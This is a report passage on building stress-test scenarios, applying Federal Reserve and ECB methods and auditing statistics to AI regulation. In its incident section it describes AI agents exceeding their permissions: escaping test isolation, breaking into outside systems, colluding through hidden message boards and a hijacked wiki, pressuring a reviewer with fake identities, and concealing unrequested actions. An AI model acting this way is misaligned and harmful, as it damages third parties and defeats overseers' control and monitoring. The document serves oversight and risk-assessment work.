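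The regulator would first need a measure of severity. NERC could rank cold nights by temperature whether or not the power failed, because temperature measures the hazard rather than the damage. The damage from an AI incident depends partly on luck. Suppose one agent finds a password to a hospital's records and does nothing with it, while another deletes a user's holiday photographs. A ranking by harm would place the deletion higher. To choose scenarios, the regulator would do better to rank incidents by what the agent did without permission and how much it could have reached.

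The bigger problem is that the record is short. Companies have given agents wide access to their computers for only a few years, and developers replace models within months, so an incident from two years ago may reveal little about current models. Rapid growth in use makes the record an even weaker guide. Suppose that people gave agents 1 million tasks in the first year, 2 million in the second and 4 million in the third, and will give them 8 million in the fourth. Even if tasks become no more dangerous, so that each is equally likely to produce the worst incident of the four years, the chance that it comes in the fourth year is 8 ÷ 15, or 53 per cent.

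The record is also biased. Weather stations take readings every hour, but many AI incidents are recorded only if someone notices and chooses to report them. Ziosi and colleagues warned that this reporting may favour the cases that attract the most attention. Developers also know more about their own failures than anyone else does, and may prefer not to publish them.

Records of test failures have a different bias, because testers mostly find what they look for. Suppose a developer runs 900 hacking tests, of which 45 reveal a problem, and 100 tests of whether an agent oversteps its instructions, of which 10 do. Hacking accounts for most of the recorded failures, even though overstepping has the higher failure rate (10 per cent, against 5 per cent for hacking). A hazard that nobody has tested for will have no recorded failures.

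A regulator could reduce these biases by making developers report near misses as well as harm, on a standard form that covers the agent's task, its permissions and what it did. Developers would also need to report how many tasks of each type their models carried out and how many tests of each type they ran. The regulator could then compare incident rates instead of counting news reports.

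## Building scenarios when the record is too short

An AI regulator with a few years of incident reports can't choose a scenario by ranking past events, as NERC does with heat waves. Bank supervisors have a milder version of this problem. According to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the United States has had only five severe recessions in the past half-century, and a pandemic caused one of them.

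Supervisors and researchers have developed three ways to build a scenario from a short record. They can set its severity by rule, use a computer to search for the most damaging plausible combination of shocks, or start from a failure and work out what could cause it.

### Setting severity by rule

The Federal Reserve builds the recession scenario for its annual stress test around the unemployment rate. It has rules, called guides, for how far unemployment, house prices and other variables should move. The guides for unemployment and house prices were in place by 2019. It proposed the others in November 2025, and the 2026 scenario is consistent with all of them. On 30 September the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised changes meant to make the test more transparent.

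Under the unemployment guide, the rate rises by 3 to 5 percentage points. If that leaves it below 10 per cent, the Federal Reserve will in most cases raise it to at least 10. For a starting rate *u* and a chosen rise *r*, the peak is normally

the larger of 10 and *u* + *r*, with *r* between 3 and 5.

The Federal Reserve started its final 2026 scenario from a rate of 4.5 per cent. Even the largest rise in the range would have taken unemployment only to 9.5 per cent, so the floor applied, and the rate climbs 5.5 points to 10 per cent. Officials have a real choice of peak only when unemployment starts above 5 per cent:

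| Starting rate | Peaks the guide allows |
|---|---|
| 4.5% | 10% |
| 6% | 10% to 11% |
| 8% | 11% to 13% |

Banks tend to take on more risk in good times, when low losses hide it, so the floor makes the rise larger after a boom. The rise is smaller in a slump, when a harsher test could lead banks to cut lending just as borrowers most need credit. Economists call a rule procyclical if it deepens booms and slumps in this way.

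Unemployment rose by 3 to 5 percentage points in the four severe recessions before the pandemic, so the rise in the 2026 scenario is slightly larger than any of these. The Federal Reserve describes 10 per cent as the average level that unemployment reaches in severe recessions. In the three most recent before the pandemic, it peaked at between 8 and 11 per cent. With so few cases, one more recession could shift the average noticeably.

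A formula also sets the path to the peak. With a peak in the seventh quarter, the rate after *t* quarters is

4.5 + (11 ÷ 7)*t* − (5.5 ÷ 49)*t*².

This gives about 6.0 per cent after one quarter, 9.0 after four and 10 after seven. Four-fifths of the rise comes in the first year, which leaves banks little time to adapt.

House prices need a different rule because they do not reliably fall in recessions. The guide uses the ratio of house prices to disposable income per person, which must fall by 25 per cent or to its early 2012 low, whichever is the larger drop. If the ratio were 140 on an index where the 2012 low was 100, it would have to fall by 29 per cent. If it were 120, a return to 100 would be a drop of only 17 per cent, so the 25 per cent minimum would apply.

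The minimum is the average fall in three national housing slumps since 1980. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that the 2007–09 slump, with a fall of more than 40 per cent, heavily influences this average. It found further support for the minimum in regional slumps in Texas, California and New England, each of which set off a regional banking crisis. In the 2026 scenario, house prices fall by about 30 per cent. Incomes change little, so the 2012 low must have determined the size of the fall.

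For share prices, the guide starts with a 50 per cent fall and adds half of the past year's percentage rise, up to 10 points. Shares had risen 16 per cent, so they fall by 58 per cent in the scenario, compared with 48 per cent in the 2007–09 crisis. The rule can therefore produce a shock larger than any recent one without anyone having to justify it again each year.

The Federal Reserve then uses a published economic model to calculate national output from the unemployment path. In the final scenario, output falls by 4.6 per cent. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026) reports that one respondent could not reproduce the output figure in the earlier proposal, calculating a fall of about 4.1 per cent instead of 4.8. The Federal Reserve replied by publishing the missing steps, which matter because a rule restrains officials only if outsiders can redo the calculation.

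### How much the rules leave to judgement

The guides fix some values closely and leave a range for others:

| Variable | Guide | Final 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Up 3 to 5 points, or to at least 10% | Peaks at 10% |
| House prices | Ratio to income down 25%, or to its 2012 low | Down about 30% |
| Share prices | Down 40% to 60%, by formula | Down about 58% |
| Commercial property prices | Down 30% to 45% | Down 39% |
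| Extra yield on BBB-rated company bonds over government bonds | 5 to 6 points | 5.7 points |
| VIX, an index of expected share-price swings | 65 to 75 | 72 |

Where the guides allowed a range of values, the Federal Reserve mostly picked ones in or near the most severe third. It cited economic conditions, including a 41 per cent rise in share prices over two years, and its wish for a cautious test.

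The choice can matter a good deal. Suppose a lender has a loan of 65 secured on a building worth 100, and the borrower stops paying. If prices have fallen by 30 per cent, the building still covers the loan. The lender loses 4 if they have fallen by 39 per cent, and 10 if they have fallen by 45 per cent.

Banks and their critics object to the guides for opposite reasons. SIFMA's *Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios Improve Transparency* (2025), a statement on behalf of six financial trade associations, welcomed the guides. But the associations also complained, in a letter quoted in *Banking Associations Urge Fed to Revise 2026 Stress Tests*, that the Federal Reserve would still decide critical parts of the scenario at its discretion. Another respondent told the Federal Reserve that the guides would make the test easier to game and give the public "false comfort".

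Both complaints have some basis. Anyone can now predict that unemployment in the scenario will peak at 10 per cent whenever it starts below 5 per cent, while officials still choose how far commercial property prices fall. Predictable severity is the smaller worry, because a bank that expects a deep recession can prepare by holding more capital, which is what supervisors want. But the bank can also buy assets that gain value in recessions and may be dangerous in other conditions.

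The Federal Reserve can add "salient risks" to its scenarios. These are dangers that stand out in a particular year, such as an overpriced asset or trouble in a foreign economy. This option is the part of the framework best suited to a new hazard. However, the Federal Reserve acknowledges that aiming for a steady overall severity gives such risks less weight, and it accepts this to make its scenarios more predictable.

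The Federal Reserve argues that no single scenario can cover every contingency, so it makes its hypothetical recession severe enough that banks able to withstand it should also survive other events that cause similar losses. This argument is sound for banks that lose money in a recession, but it fails for a bank that gains from some of the shocks. In the 2026 scenario, the yield on ten-year government bonds falls by 1.8 percentage points, so bonds like Silicon Valley Bank's would gain value. If officials made the recession deeper and lowered yields further in the scenario, the bonds would gain even more, and the bank's vulnerability to rising yields would be harder to see.

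One respondent also objected that the variables move together in an implausible way. The Federal Reserve replied that past recessions have differed and that the combination need not match any of them. That is reasonable, but the guides set most variables one at a time, and no guide includes a measure of how plausible the combination is.

The Federal Reserve considered a more statistical approach, in which a model would identify an outcome with a chosen probability, such as 1 or 5 per cent. It preferred its own approach because that guarantees a recession of a known severity and is easier to explain. It also pointed out that any estimate of the probability depends on the model.

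### Searching for the worst plausible combination

*How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (2009), by Thomas Breuer and co-authors, proposes a method that deals with combinations directly. The method measures how far a scenario lies from the expected state of the world, then searches for the largest loss within a chosen distance.

The measure has to allow for the way that variables usually move together. If unemployment and house-price falls tend to coincide, a scenario with both is more plausible than one in which unemployment soars and house prices stay put. Statisticians use the Mahalanobis distance for this purpose. Write *x* for the list of shocks, measured from their expected values, and Σ for the covariance matrix, a table of how much each variable varies and how closely each pair moves together. The distance is

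√(*x*ᵀΣ⁻¹*x*).

With a single variable, this is simply the number of standard deviations from the expected value.

Let *w* be the list of weights, which give the loss from one unit of each shock. If the total loss is *w*ᵀ*x*, so that doubling every shock doubles the loss, the largest loss within distance *k* is

*k*√(*w*ᵀΣ*w*).

Consider a bank exposed to two factors, a fall in house prices and a rise in unemployment. Both have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The bank loses 1 for each unit of the first and 2 for each unit of the second, and the regulator sets *k* at 3. Then

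*w*ᵀΣ*w* = 1² + 2² + 2 × 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 7,

and the worst loss is 3 × √7, or about 7.94.

An official writing a scenario by hand might start with a severe fall in house prices, at 3, and put unemployment at the value that would usually accompany it, 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The loss would be 3 + 2 × 1.5 = 6. For these two factors the squared distance is (*x*₁² − *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₂²) ÷ 0.75, so a reader can check that the official's scenario is exactly as plausible as the worst one:

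| Scenario | House-price shock | Unemployment shock | Distance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices alone | 3 | 0 | 3.46 | 3 |
| Written by hand | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Found by search | 2.27 | 2.83 | 3 | 7.94 |

The search finds a loss almost a third larger because it puts more of the shock on unemployment, to which the bank is more exposed. Moving one factor and leaving the other unchanged, a common mistake shown in the first row, makes the scenario both less plausible and less damaging.

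The search also shows the bank what to fix, since unemployment accounts for about 71 per cent of the worst loss. But for a bank with the weights reversed, the worst scenario would have the larger shock to house prices. A regulator that wants one common scenario would have to search with the combined exposures of all the banks. Alternatively, a regulator could fix the factors and *k* and let each bank find its own worst case, as the largest-counterparty rule does.

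The method still depends on the record, because Σ has to be estimated from it. If the correlation rose to 0.9 in a crisis, the worst loss would be 8.80. If the true standard deviations were twice the estimates, it would be 15.87. A short record can easily produce errors of that kind, as it did for the bankers who reported a run of 25-standard-deviation days. Later work by Breuer and Imre Csiszár partly addresses this by searching over alternative probability distributions as well as individual scenarios, but someone still has to decide how far those distributions can differ from the original model.

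The share of outcomes beyond a given *k* also rises with the number of factors. If the factors follow a bell-shaped distribution, about 1 per cent of outcomes lie beyond distance 3 when there are two factors, and about 53 per cent do when there are ten. With ten factors, a supposedly extreme limit would therefore exclude more than half of the outcomes. A regulator therefore has to settle the factors before it chooses *k*.

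The search cannot find a hazard outside the chosen factors. Suppose the example had a third factor, independent of the others, with a variance of 1 and a weight of 4, which might represent a cyberattack that shuts down the bank's payments. The worst loss at distance 3 would then be 3 × √23, or about 14.39. An analyst who left the factor out would still report 7.94, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the omission.

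### Starting from the failure

In a reverse stress test, the organisation starts from a fixed loss and explains how it could happen. *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (European Central Bank, 2026) describes such a test with 110 banks that the ECB supervises directly. The ECB contrasts it with the regular European test, in which every bank faces the same scenario.

Each bank had to describe geopolitical events that would cut its core capital ratio (core capital as a share of risk-weighted assets) by at least 3 percentage points, for example from 15 to 12 per cent. The ECB chose this figure because, over the past 15 to 20 years, when an EU country's banking sector lost capital in a given year, it typically lost 2.25 to 2.5 points. About a fifth of the banks chose a larger loss. Banks could assume changes in interest rates, but no government rescue beyond measures already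 approved.

The banks named a wide range of causes, most commonly military conflict, disrupted supplies of energy and other goods, economic sanctions, loss of confidence in the economy, political instability and cyberattacks. About a quarter mentioned a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Others described an escalation of the war in Ukraine, a trade rupture between China and the United States, or tension over Taiwan. Asked separately about disruption to their operations, 86 banks listed cyberattacks, and 57 ranked them first.

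The economic effects varied too. Some banks described an ordinary recession and others a slump with high inflation. Interest rates rose in some scenarios and fell in others, whereas a single common recession scenario can cover only one direction.

The ECB also found faults in the answers. Some scenarios had no clear connection to the loans most vulnerable to the events described. The size of the shocks needed to reach the target varied greatly between banks. A bank that needs a very large shock may be unusually safe, or its models may barely respond to shocks, and the answer alone does not show which. Several banks projected hardly any strain on their cash despite losing so much capital.

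Many of the proposed remedies would work less well if all the banks tried them at once. About 59 per cent of the banks would cut or suspend dividends, 40 per cent would sell loans or other assets, and 22 per cent would seek new capital. A bank can sell its loans at a fair price in an ordinary year, but in a crisis the likely buyers may be selling too. The supervisor could see this problem only because it had every bank's plan.

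The ECB attributes most of these faults to "some" banks without giving numbers, so it is hard to judge how common they were. Weaknesses in a bank's analysis may count against it in the supervisor's review of its governance and could raise its capital requirement.

### Convenient and implausible causes

Because the loss is fixed, a bank gains nothing by claiming that it would lose less, but it may still choose a cause that suits it. It could blame a war so extreme that nobody would expect the bank to prepare for it, or an event for which it already has a remedy, and leave out a weakness in its own management. The ECB asked for the scenario most relevant to each bank, which need not be the most likely one, so an improbable scenario could still be an acceptable answer.

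The earlier example shows how explaining a loss by one convenient cause can understate its probability. Suppose the stated loss is 6 and the bank explains it with the handwritten scenario, a shock of 3 to house prices. Under a bell curve, a shock at least that large has a chance of about 1 in 740. But milder shocks of 1.71 to house prices and 2.14 to unemployment together cause the same loss. The chance of losing at least 6 from any combination of the two factors is about 1 in 86. The bank's scenario is possible, but using its probability makes the failure seem almost nine times less likely than it is.

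A supervisor could reduce this problem by asking for the most plausible route to the loss as well as the bank's preferred story. For a stated loss *L*, the smallest distance at which it can occur is

*L* ÷ √(*w*ᵀΣ*w*),

which in the example is 6 ÷ √7, or 2.27, compared with 3 for the bank's scenario. This is worst-case search run backwards, so it has the same blind spot. The supervisor could therefore also require a second cause from outside the bank's usual models. The ECB did something similar when it compared the banks' shocks with historical experience, which helps to identify implausible scenarios but is less help with a plausible one that leaves out the real weakness.

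The three methods need different information and produce different results:

| | Severity rule | Worst-case search | Reverse stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator fixes | How far the main variables move | The factors and the distance *k* | The loss |
| What comes out | One scenario for everyone | The worst combination for given exposures | Each organisation's account of the causes |
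| Ease of comparison | High | High if all use the same factors, estimates and *k* | Low |
| Chance of finding an unlisted hazard | Low | None outside the factors | Moderate, if someone thinks of it |

A regulator that has to compare organisations should begin with a severity rule, then search for an equally plausible combination that is worse than the resulting scenario. The reverse test is a poor basis for ranking organisations, but it is the only one of the three methods in which the regulator directly asks them for causes it may not have considered.

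### Threat models as AI scenarios

AI developers and security specialists use threat models, which describe who might cause a harm, with what resources and by what steps. A threat model becomes a scenario once it is detailed enough to test. The European Code already requires developers to write such scenarios for the four risks it names, but leaves the details to them.

A severity rule could settle some of those details. For a test of help with cyberattacks, the regulator could specify an attacker with two years of programming experience, a month of free time and $5,000 to spend on computing. For a test of whether an agent oversteps its instructions, the regulator could copy the form of the unemployment guide and give the agent twice as many permissions as customers usually grant, but never fewer than it would need to alter one live database. That minimum would keep the test demanding even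 if most customers granted few permissions.

A threat model also helps testers decide which skill to measure. In this invented example, an attack has four steps, and an attacker working alone has the following chance of completing each one:

| Step | Alone | With help on one step | With some help on every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a weakness | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| Write code to exploit it | 20% | 60% | 26% |
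| Get past the defences | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| Avoid detection | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| Whole attack | 2.5% | 7.5% | 7.1% |

Each figure is the chance of success once the earlier steps have succeeded, so multiplying them gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds. A model that is very good at the hardest step triples that chance, and one that helps modestly at every step raises it almost as much. The second model would look unremarkable if testers measured only how well it writes exploits, so they need at least one test of the whole sequence.

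Experts tend to write threat models about attackers they already know. A threat model built around a criminal user would not have covered the Hugging Face attack of 2026, in which an agent went beyond the limits of a test. Experts also have no record from which to estimate the percentages in such a table. A regulator could ask several experts for independent estimates and publish the range, so that readers could see where the scenario rests on opinion.

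### Searching prompts and settings

Adversarial search is the closest AI equivalent of worst-case search. A program or a human tester varies the prompt, tools, permissions and other settings, and keeps the combinations that produce the worst behaviour. No one needs to know in advance which combinations are dangerous.

Random sampling can miss rare failures when there are many possible scenarios, which is one reason to search instead. Five settings with four options each give 1,024 combinations. If two of them lead an agent to use a password that nobody gave it, a random sample of 100 different combinations has only a 19 per cent chance of including either. A search that makes small changes to the combination with the most worrying result so far may do much better, but only if combinations similar to the two failures produce near misses.

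Plausibility is harder to define for AI than for banking, because there is no covariance matrix for prompts. If the search has no limits, testers may find a failure that depends on a nonsense string no customer would type. Such a failure matters if criminals could find the same string, but it is weak evidence about ordinary use. The regulator therefore needs separate limits for misuse and ordinary use. In tests for misuse, it could cap spending and the number of attempts at what a likely attacker could manage, in keeping with the European Code's requirement that testing match the abilities of likely misusers. In tests of ordinary use, it could allow only settings that appear in, say, at least one in 10,000 real sessions.

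The search also depends on how testers score the results. If the score counts only the use of forbidden passwords, the program can discard a case in which the agent deletes a customer's files. Some automated searches are meant to find failures that nobody has listed, but a search built for a mandatory scenario normally looks for the worst version of a known hazard.

### Working back from a stated harm

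A regulator can also run a reverse stress test on an AI developer. California's law provides suitable starting points, such as more than $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. A smaller harm may be easier to analyse, such as a hospital losing access to its patient records for two days because of an AI agent.

The developer would work backwards from the lost records. The agent must have been able to alter or delete them, something must have led it to do so, and the hospital must have been unable to restore a copy quickly. The agent might have acted on an ambiguous instruction from a member of staff, followed a command that an outsider hid in an email, or exceeded its instructions to finish a task. The developer could write a different test for each cause, while limits on what the agent can delete would protect against all three.

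A developer could build a scenario from a harm that has already happened, such as the 2026 Hugging Face attack, in which an agent under test broke into another company's computers. For this to happen, an agent must be able to reach those computers, have the skill to break in, go beyond the limits of its test, and act before anyone stops it. The developer could test each condition separately and then together. It should also look for other routes to the same result, since a list based on the 2026 attack alone would prepare developers only for a repeat of it.

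The ECB's rules suggest how to keep developers honest in such answers. The rules did not let banks count on a new government rescue, and a regulator could likewise forbid developers to assume that a customer will notice the problem in time. It could also ask for one cause within the developer's own control, such as a faulty permission setting, so that the developer could not blame everything on a highly skilled criminal. The regulator should also compare remedies across developers, because plans that look sound individually might all rely on the same small security firm, which could not help every developer on the same day.

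## Searching for hazards that no list names

Scenarios based on past attacks prepare developers for similar attacks, so testers also need open search, looking for failures without a list fixed in advance. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute disclosed that AI models under test had acted on outside computer systems without permission. The rules at least partly covered most of these hazards but left out important features of each case.

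### The incidents of summer 2026

The Hugging Face attack began as a test of hacking skill. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company meant its agents to work separately and without internet access. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to look for answers to the test. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that used an unsanctioned message board from separate test environments. Many were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

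The European Code did name the main hazards. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI, quoted in TNW's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, called the attack a warning shot on two of the Code's four risks, evidently loss of control and cyber offence. OpenAI's framework was less clear. In February, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had defended releasing another model without certain safeguards against misbehaviour. It argued that its framework required them only when a high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, which that model had not shown. The agents that attacked Hugging Face reportedly worked on their own for days. OpenAI accepted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

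Neither list had a separate entry for the hazard that agents in different tests might pool their work. The Code mentions collusion between models, but only as a possible source of risk.

The attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable. The company wrote at the time that it matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting", as KQED reported. Yet in *EU AI Act*, its March 2025 comment on a draft of the Code, Hugging Face had described loss of control as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. If the drafters had agreed, they would have removed one of the two named risks that best fit the attack 16 months later.

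*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs from its own records and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm had left them connected. They treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. One model continued even after identifying the target as real in its reasoning, while the newest model stopped once it had done so.

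The lists covered this hazard only in part. Hacking is a named risk, but Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making models behave as people intend), because the models were doing the task they were given. Neither the Code's four risks nor California's definition of catastrophic risk includes badly configured tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access, so they did not need to escape. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI said the behaviour occurred "to an extent and severity we did not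 anticipate".

Loss of control and cyber offence both apply here, but the deception falls outside the Code's definition of harmful manipulation, which concerns large populations and powerful decision-makers. A developer could therefore test carefully for election propaganda and never examine how an agent treats a single software reviewer who is blocking it.

In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the agents wrote about 18,000 posts over two months before outside researchers found them. This case caused no measurable harm and fits the lists least well. The Code sets deadlines for reporting cybersecurity breaches and serious harm but no obvious deadline for strange behaviour with no victim, though OpenAI did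 send the Commission a report.

American reporting laws have a similar gap. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define reportable incidents identically. Three of the four categories require more actual harm than the Hugging Face attack caused. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that the attack clearly met that test either. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that the AI Act's disputed exemption for testing probably removed the European reporting duty too.

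### Reading the records

The open search that takes the least effort is to read the records of tests already run. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day, although the earliest dated from April. It had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Someone also has to recognise what the records contain. A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board in late May, about six weeks before the attack. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how important the board was, and testing resumed. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company later found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

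### Red-teaming and automated auditing

Red-teaming is adversarial testing by specialists, who adapt their approach to the model's responses. Their advantage over a fixed test is that they may notice something they were not looking for. A nurse testing a hospital's AI agent for privacy leaks might see that the agent had also changed a patient's dose, which a privacy score would not record. But this work is slow because people have to set up each environment, run the model and read long transcripts.

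In automated auditing, other models do much of this work. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a free tool of this kind. A researcher writes a short "seed" instruction, for example to create a scenario in which a hospital's AI system finds that it could switch off monitoring of its own recommendations. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates the files and tools. If an approach fails, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another. A judge model scores the transcript on 36 measures, including a catch-all for anything worrying, and researchers read the transcripts with the most interesting scores.

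Anthropic expanded the seed library in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026). *AuditBench* (2026), a test of auditing methods, also used Petri. The three set-ups were:

| | Petri | Petri 2.0 | *AuditBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed instructions | 111 | 181 | 106 |
| Runs of each seed | One with each of 5 auditors | One with each of 2 auditors | Three with 1 auditor |
| Transcripts per model tested | 555 | 362 | About 318 |
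| Judges scoring each transcript | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The first trial, on 14 models, found deception, attempts to undermine oversight and help with misuse. More surprisingly, some models tried to report apparent wrongdoing at a fictional company to outsiders, even when the conduct was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. A fixed test of whether models report fraud could have scored this tendency as good behaviour.

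In the second trial, Grok 4, a model from xAI, would take action that nobody had asked for and then misrepresent it when questioned. Separate tests of initiative and honesty might have produced two poor scores without revealing that the model's dishonesty concealed its unrequested actions.

Petri still depends heavily on people to think of hazards. Anthropic found that models were good at turning one seed into many variants but not especially good at inventing strategies. The January 2026 seeds included collusion between agents, so testers had thought of it six months before the Hugging Face attack. But a simulated conversation about collusion is a poor test of whether hundreds of agents in supposedly separate environments would find one another.

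Anthropic's newer tool, Bloom, examines one chosen behaviour in depth, and the company has since combined it with Petri. *ANCHOR* (2026) applies automated auditing to agents that work through the command line.

### How often auditors miss a flaw

Nobody can measure an auditor's miss rate on an ordinary model, because nobody has a complete list of the model's flaws. *AuditBench* avoids this problem by using models with known hidden behaviours. An auditor that finds 30 of 40 planted flaws has a miss rate of 25 per cent for flaws of that kind, though natural flaws may be harder to find.

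A search can miss a flaw at several stages. Suppose a scenario has a 50 per cent chance of bringing the flaw out, the judge has an 80 per cent chance of scoring that transcript highly, and a reader has a 75 per cent chance of seeing why it matters. The chance of finding the flaw is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 30 per cent. In the Petri set-up in *AuditBench*, the investigating agent received only the 50 highest-scoring transcripts of about 318, so it could miss a flaw because the judge had underrated it.

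Judges and auditors also introduce errors. Anthropic found slight evidence that some judges favour models from their own developer. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the behaviour an auditor elicits can depend on the background material it receives, so two audits of the same model may differ for reasons unrelated to the model.

Even improving a test can hide failures. Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic so that fewer models would recognise them as tests. Several models then took fewer unrequested actions, but this did not necessarily mean they were safer. After reading the transcripts, researchers thought the likely reason was that some models had missed the opportunities for bad behaviour, which were now less obvious.

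### Estimating what remains unfound

The pattern of failures already found can help testers estimate how many they have missed. Suppose they complete 2,000 runs and sort the failures into types, such as "used a password without permission". They see 12 types once each and 6 types twice each, and the rest more often. If *f*₁ is the number of types seen once and *n* the number of runs, the chance that the next run shows a new type is about

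*f*₁ ÷ *n* = 12 ÷ 2,000, or 0.6 per cent.

To see why, assume that no run shows more than one type. A run picked at random from the 2,000 then has a 12 in 2,000 chance of containing a type that appears in none of the others. That type would be new to someone who had read only the other 1,999 runs, and the next run has almost the same chance of showing a type that is new to someone who has read all 2,000. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good.

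A related formula, due to the statistician Anne Chao, estimates how many types nobody has seen. Suppose each type turns up λ times on average in *n* runs, where λ differs from type to type, and the counts vary as they usually do for rare independent events. The expected numbers of types seen never, once and twice are

*f*₀ = Σ*e*^(−λ), *f*₁ = Σλ*e*^(−λ) and *f*₂ = ½Σλ²*e*^(−λ),

where each sum runs over all types. A standard result in algebra, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, says that *f*₁² cannot exceed *f*₀ × 2*f*₂. Therefore

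*f*₀ ≥ *f*₁² ÷ 2*f*₂ = 144 ÷ 12 = 12.

At least about 12 types remain unseen. This is a minimum because there could be any number of types too rare to have appeared in the data.

Anthropic's review provides a real, if very small, example. Of its three incidents, one occurred in four runs and the other two in one run each. The chance that another run of the same sort would reveal a new incident is about 2 ÷ 141,006, or 1 in 70,000. Because no incident occurred in exactly two runs, Chao's formula would divide by zero, but a corrected version,

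*f*₁(*f*₁ − 1) ÷ 2(*f*₂ + 1),

gives 1, which suggests at least one more kind of incident to find. With so few cases this is only a rough guide. The reviewers were also looking for unauthorised access to real systems, so the estimate does not cover other failures.

Using two teams gives a separate estimate of how many flaws remain unfound. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's 20, so it seems to catch about half of all flaws, which implies a total of 15 ÷ 0.5 = 30. The teams have found 25 between them and missed about 5. If they tend to miss the same flaws, their findings will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. A regulator would therefore learn more from two teams with different backgrounds and auditor models.

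### When testers find nothing

A model can pass every test run and still fail often in use. If a failure has probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.3 per cent, so 1,000 runs without a failure rule out only rates above about 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If people gave the model a million tasks a day, a rate just below that would mean almost 3,000 failures daily.

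In AISI's exercise, all the unsanctioned actions came from two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had none in 44 runs combined. Even if those five all had the same failure rate, 44 clean runs would be consistent with a rate as high as 6.6 per cent. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent), so there is good evidence that it differs from those five, but not that the five are safe.

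Finding very rare failures takes very large searches. The six runs that Anthropic found were about 1 in 23,500. A search of 2,000 runs would have had only an 8 per cent chance of including one.

### When use does not resemble testing

All these estimates assume that the runs are independent and that future use will resemble the tests. Neither assumption held in the summer's incidents. In AISI's exercise, one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The 1,200 agents in OpenAI's tests also shared discoveries, so their runs were not 1,200 independent observations of how a lone agent behaves.

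Tests can make a model look more dangerous than it would be in use. Both companies had switched off some of the safeguards in their public products. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's usual instructions and software in this hacking test could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But a model may behave better in tests if it recognises them, and customers may give it longer tasks or stranger tools than testers did.

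Testers can correct for known differences between test runs and real use. Suppose 90 per cent of test runs involve coding and 10 per cent involve email, while real use is split evenly. If the agent fails in 0.1 per cent of coding tasks and 2 per cent of email tasks, the overall failure rate is 0.29 per cent in testing but 1.05 per cent in use. The correction is simple once the developer knows how people use the model, but it can't account for a kind of task that nobody tested.

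Researchers have also tried to forecast rare behaviour from small samples. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues estimated, for each request, the probability that the model would give a harmful answer, even when that probability was too small for such an answer to appear in an ordinary test. They found that the highest probability among *n* requests, *p*, grows in a regular way as *n* increases, with −ln *p* shrinking roughly as a power of *n*.

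For illustration, suppose −ln *p* halves each time the number of requests grows a hundredfold:

| Requests | −ln *p* | Chance of harm from the worst request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | About 1 in 160,000 |
| 10,000 | 6 | About 1 in 400 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | About 1 in 20 |

A developer that had measured only the first two rows could use the trend to predict the third. Jones and colleagues report successfully forecasting behaviours, including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power, across up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. At that ratio, 10,000 test requests could support a forecast for 10 million, which a popular chatbot may receive in less than a day. The method is most useful for hazards already on a list, because researchers must first name the behaviour and decide how to recognise it. It also assumes that later requests come from the same mix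 as the test requests.

### Unknown scenarios in car safety

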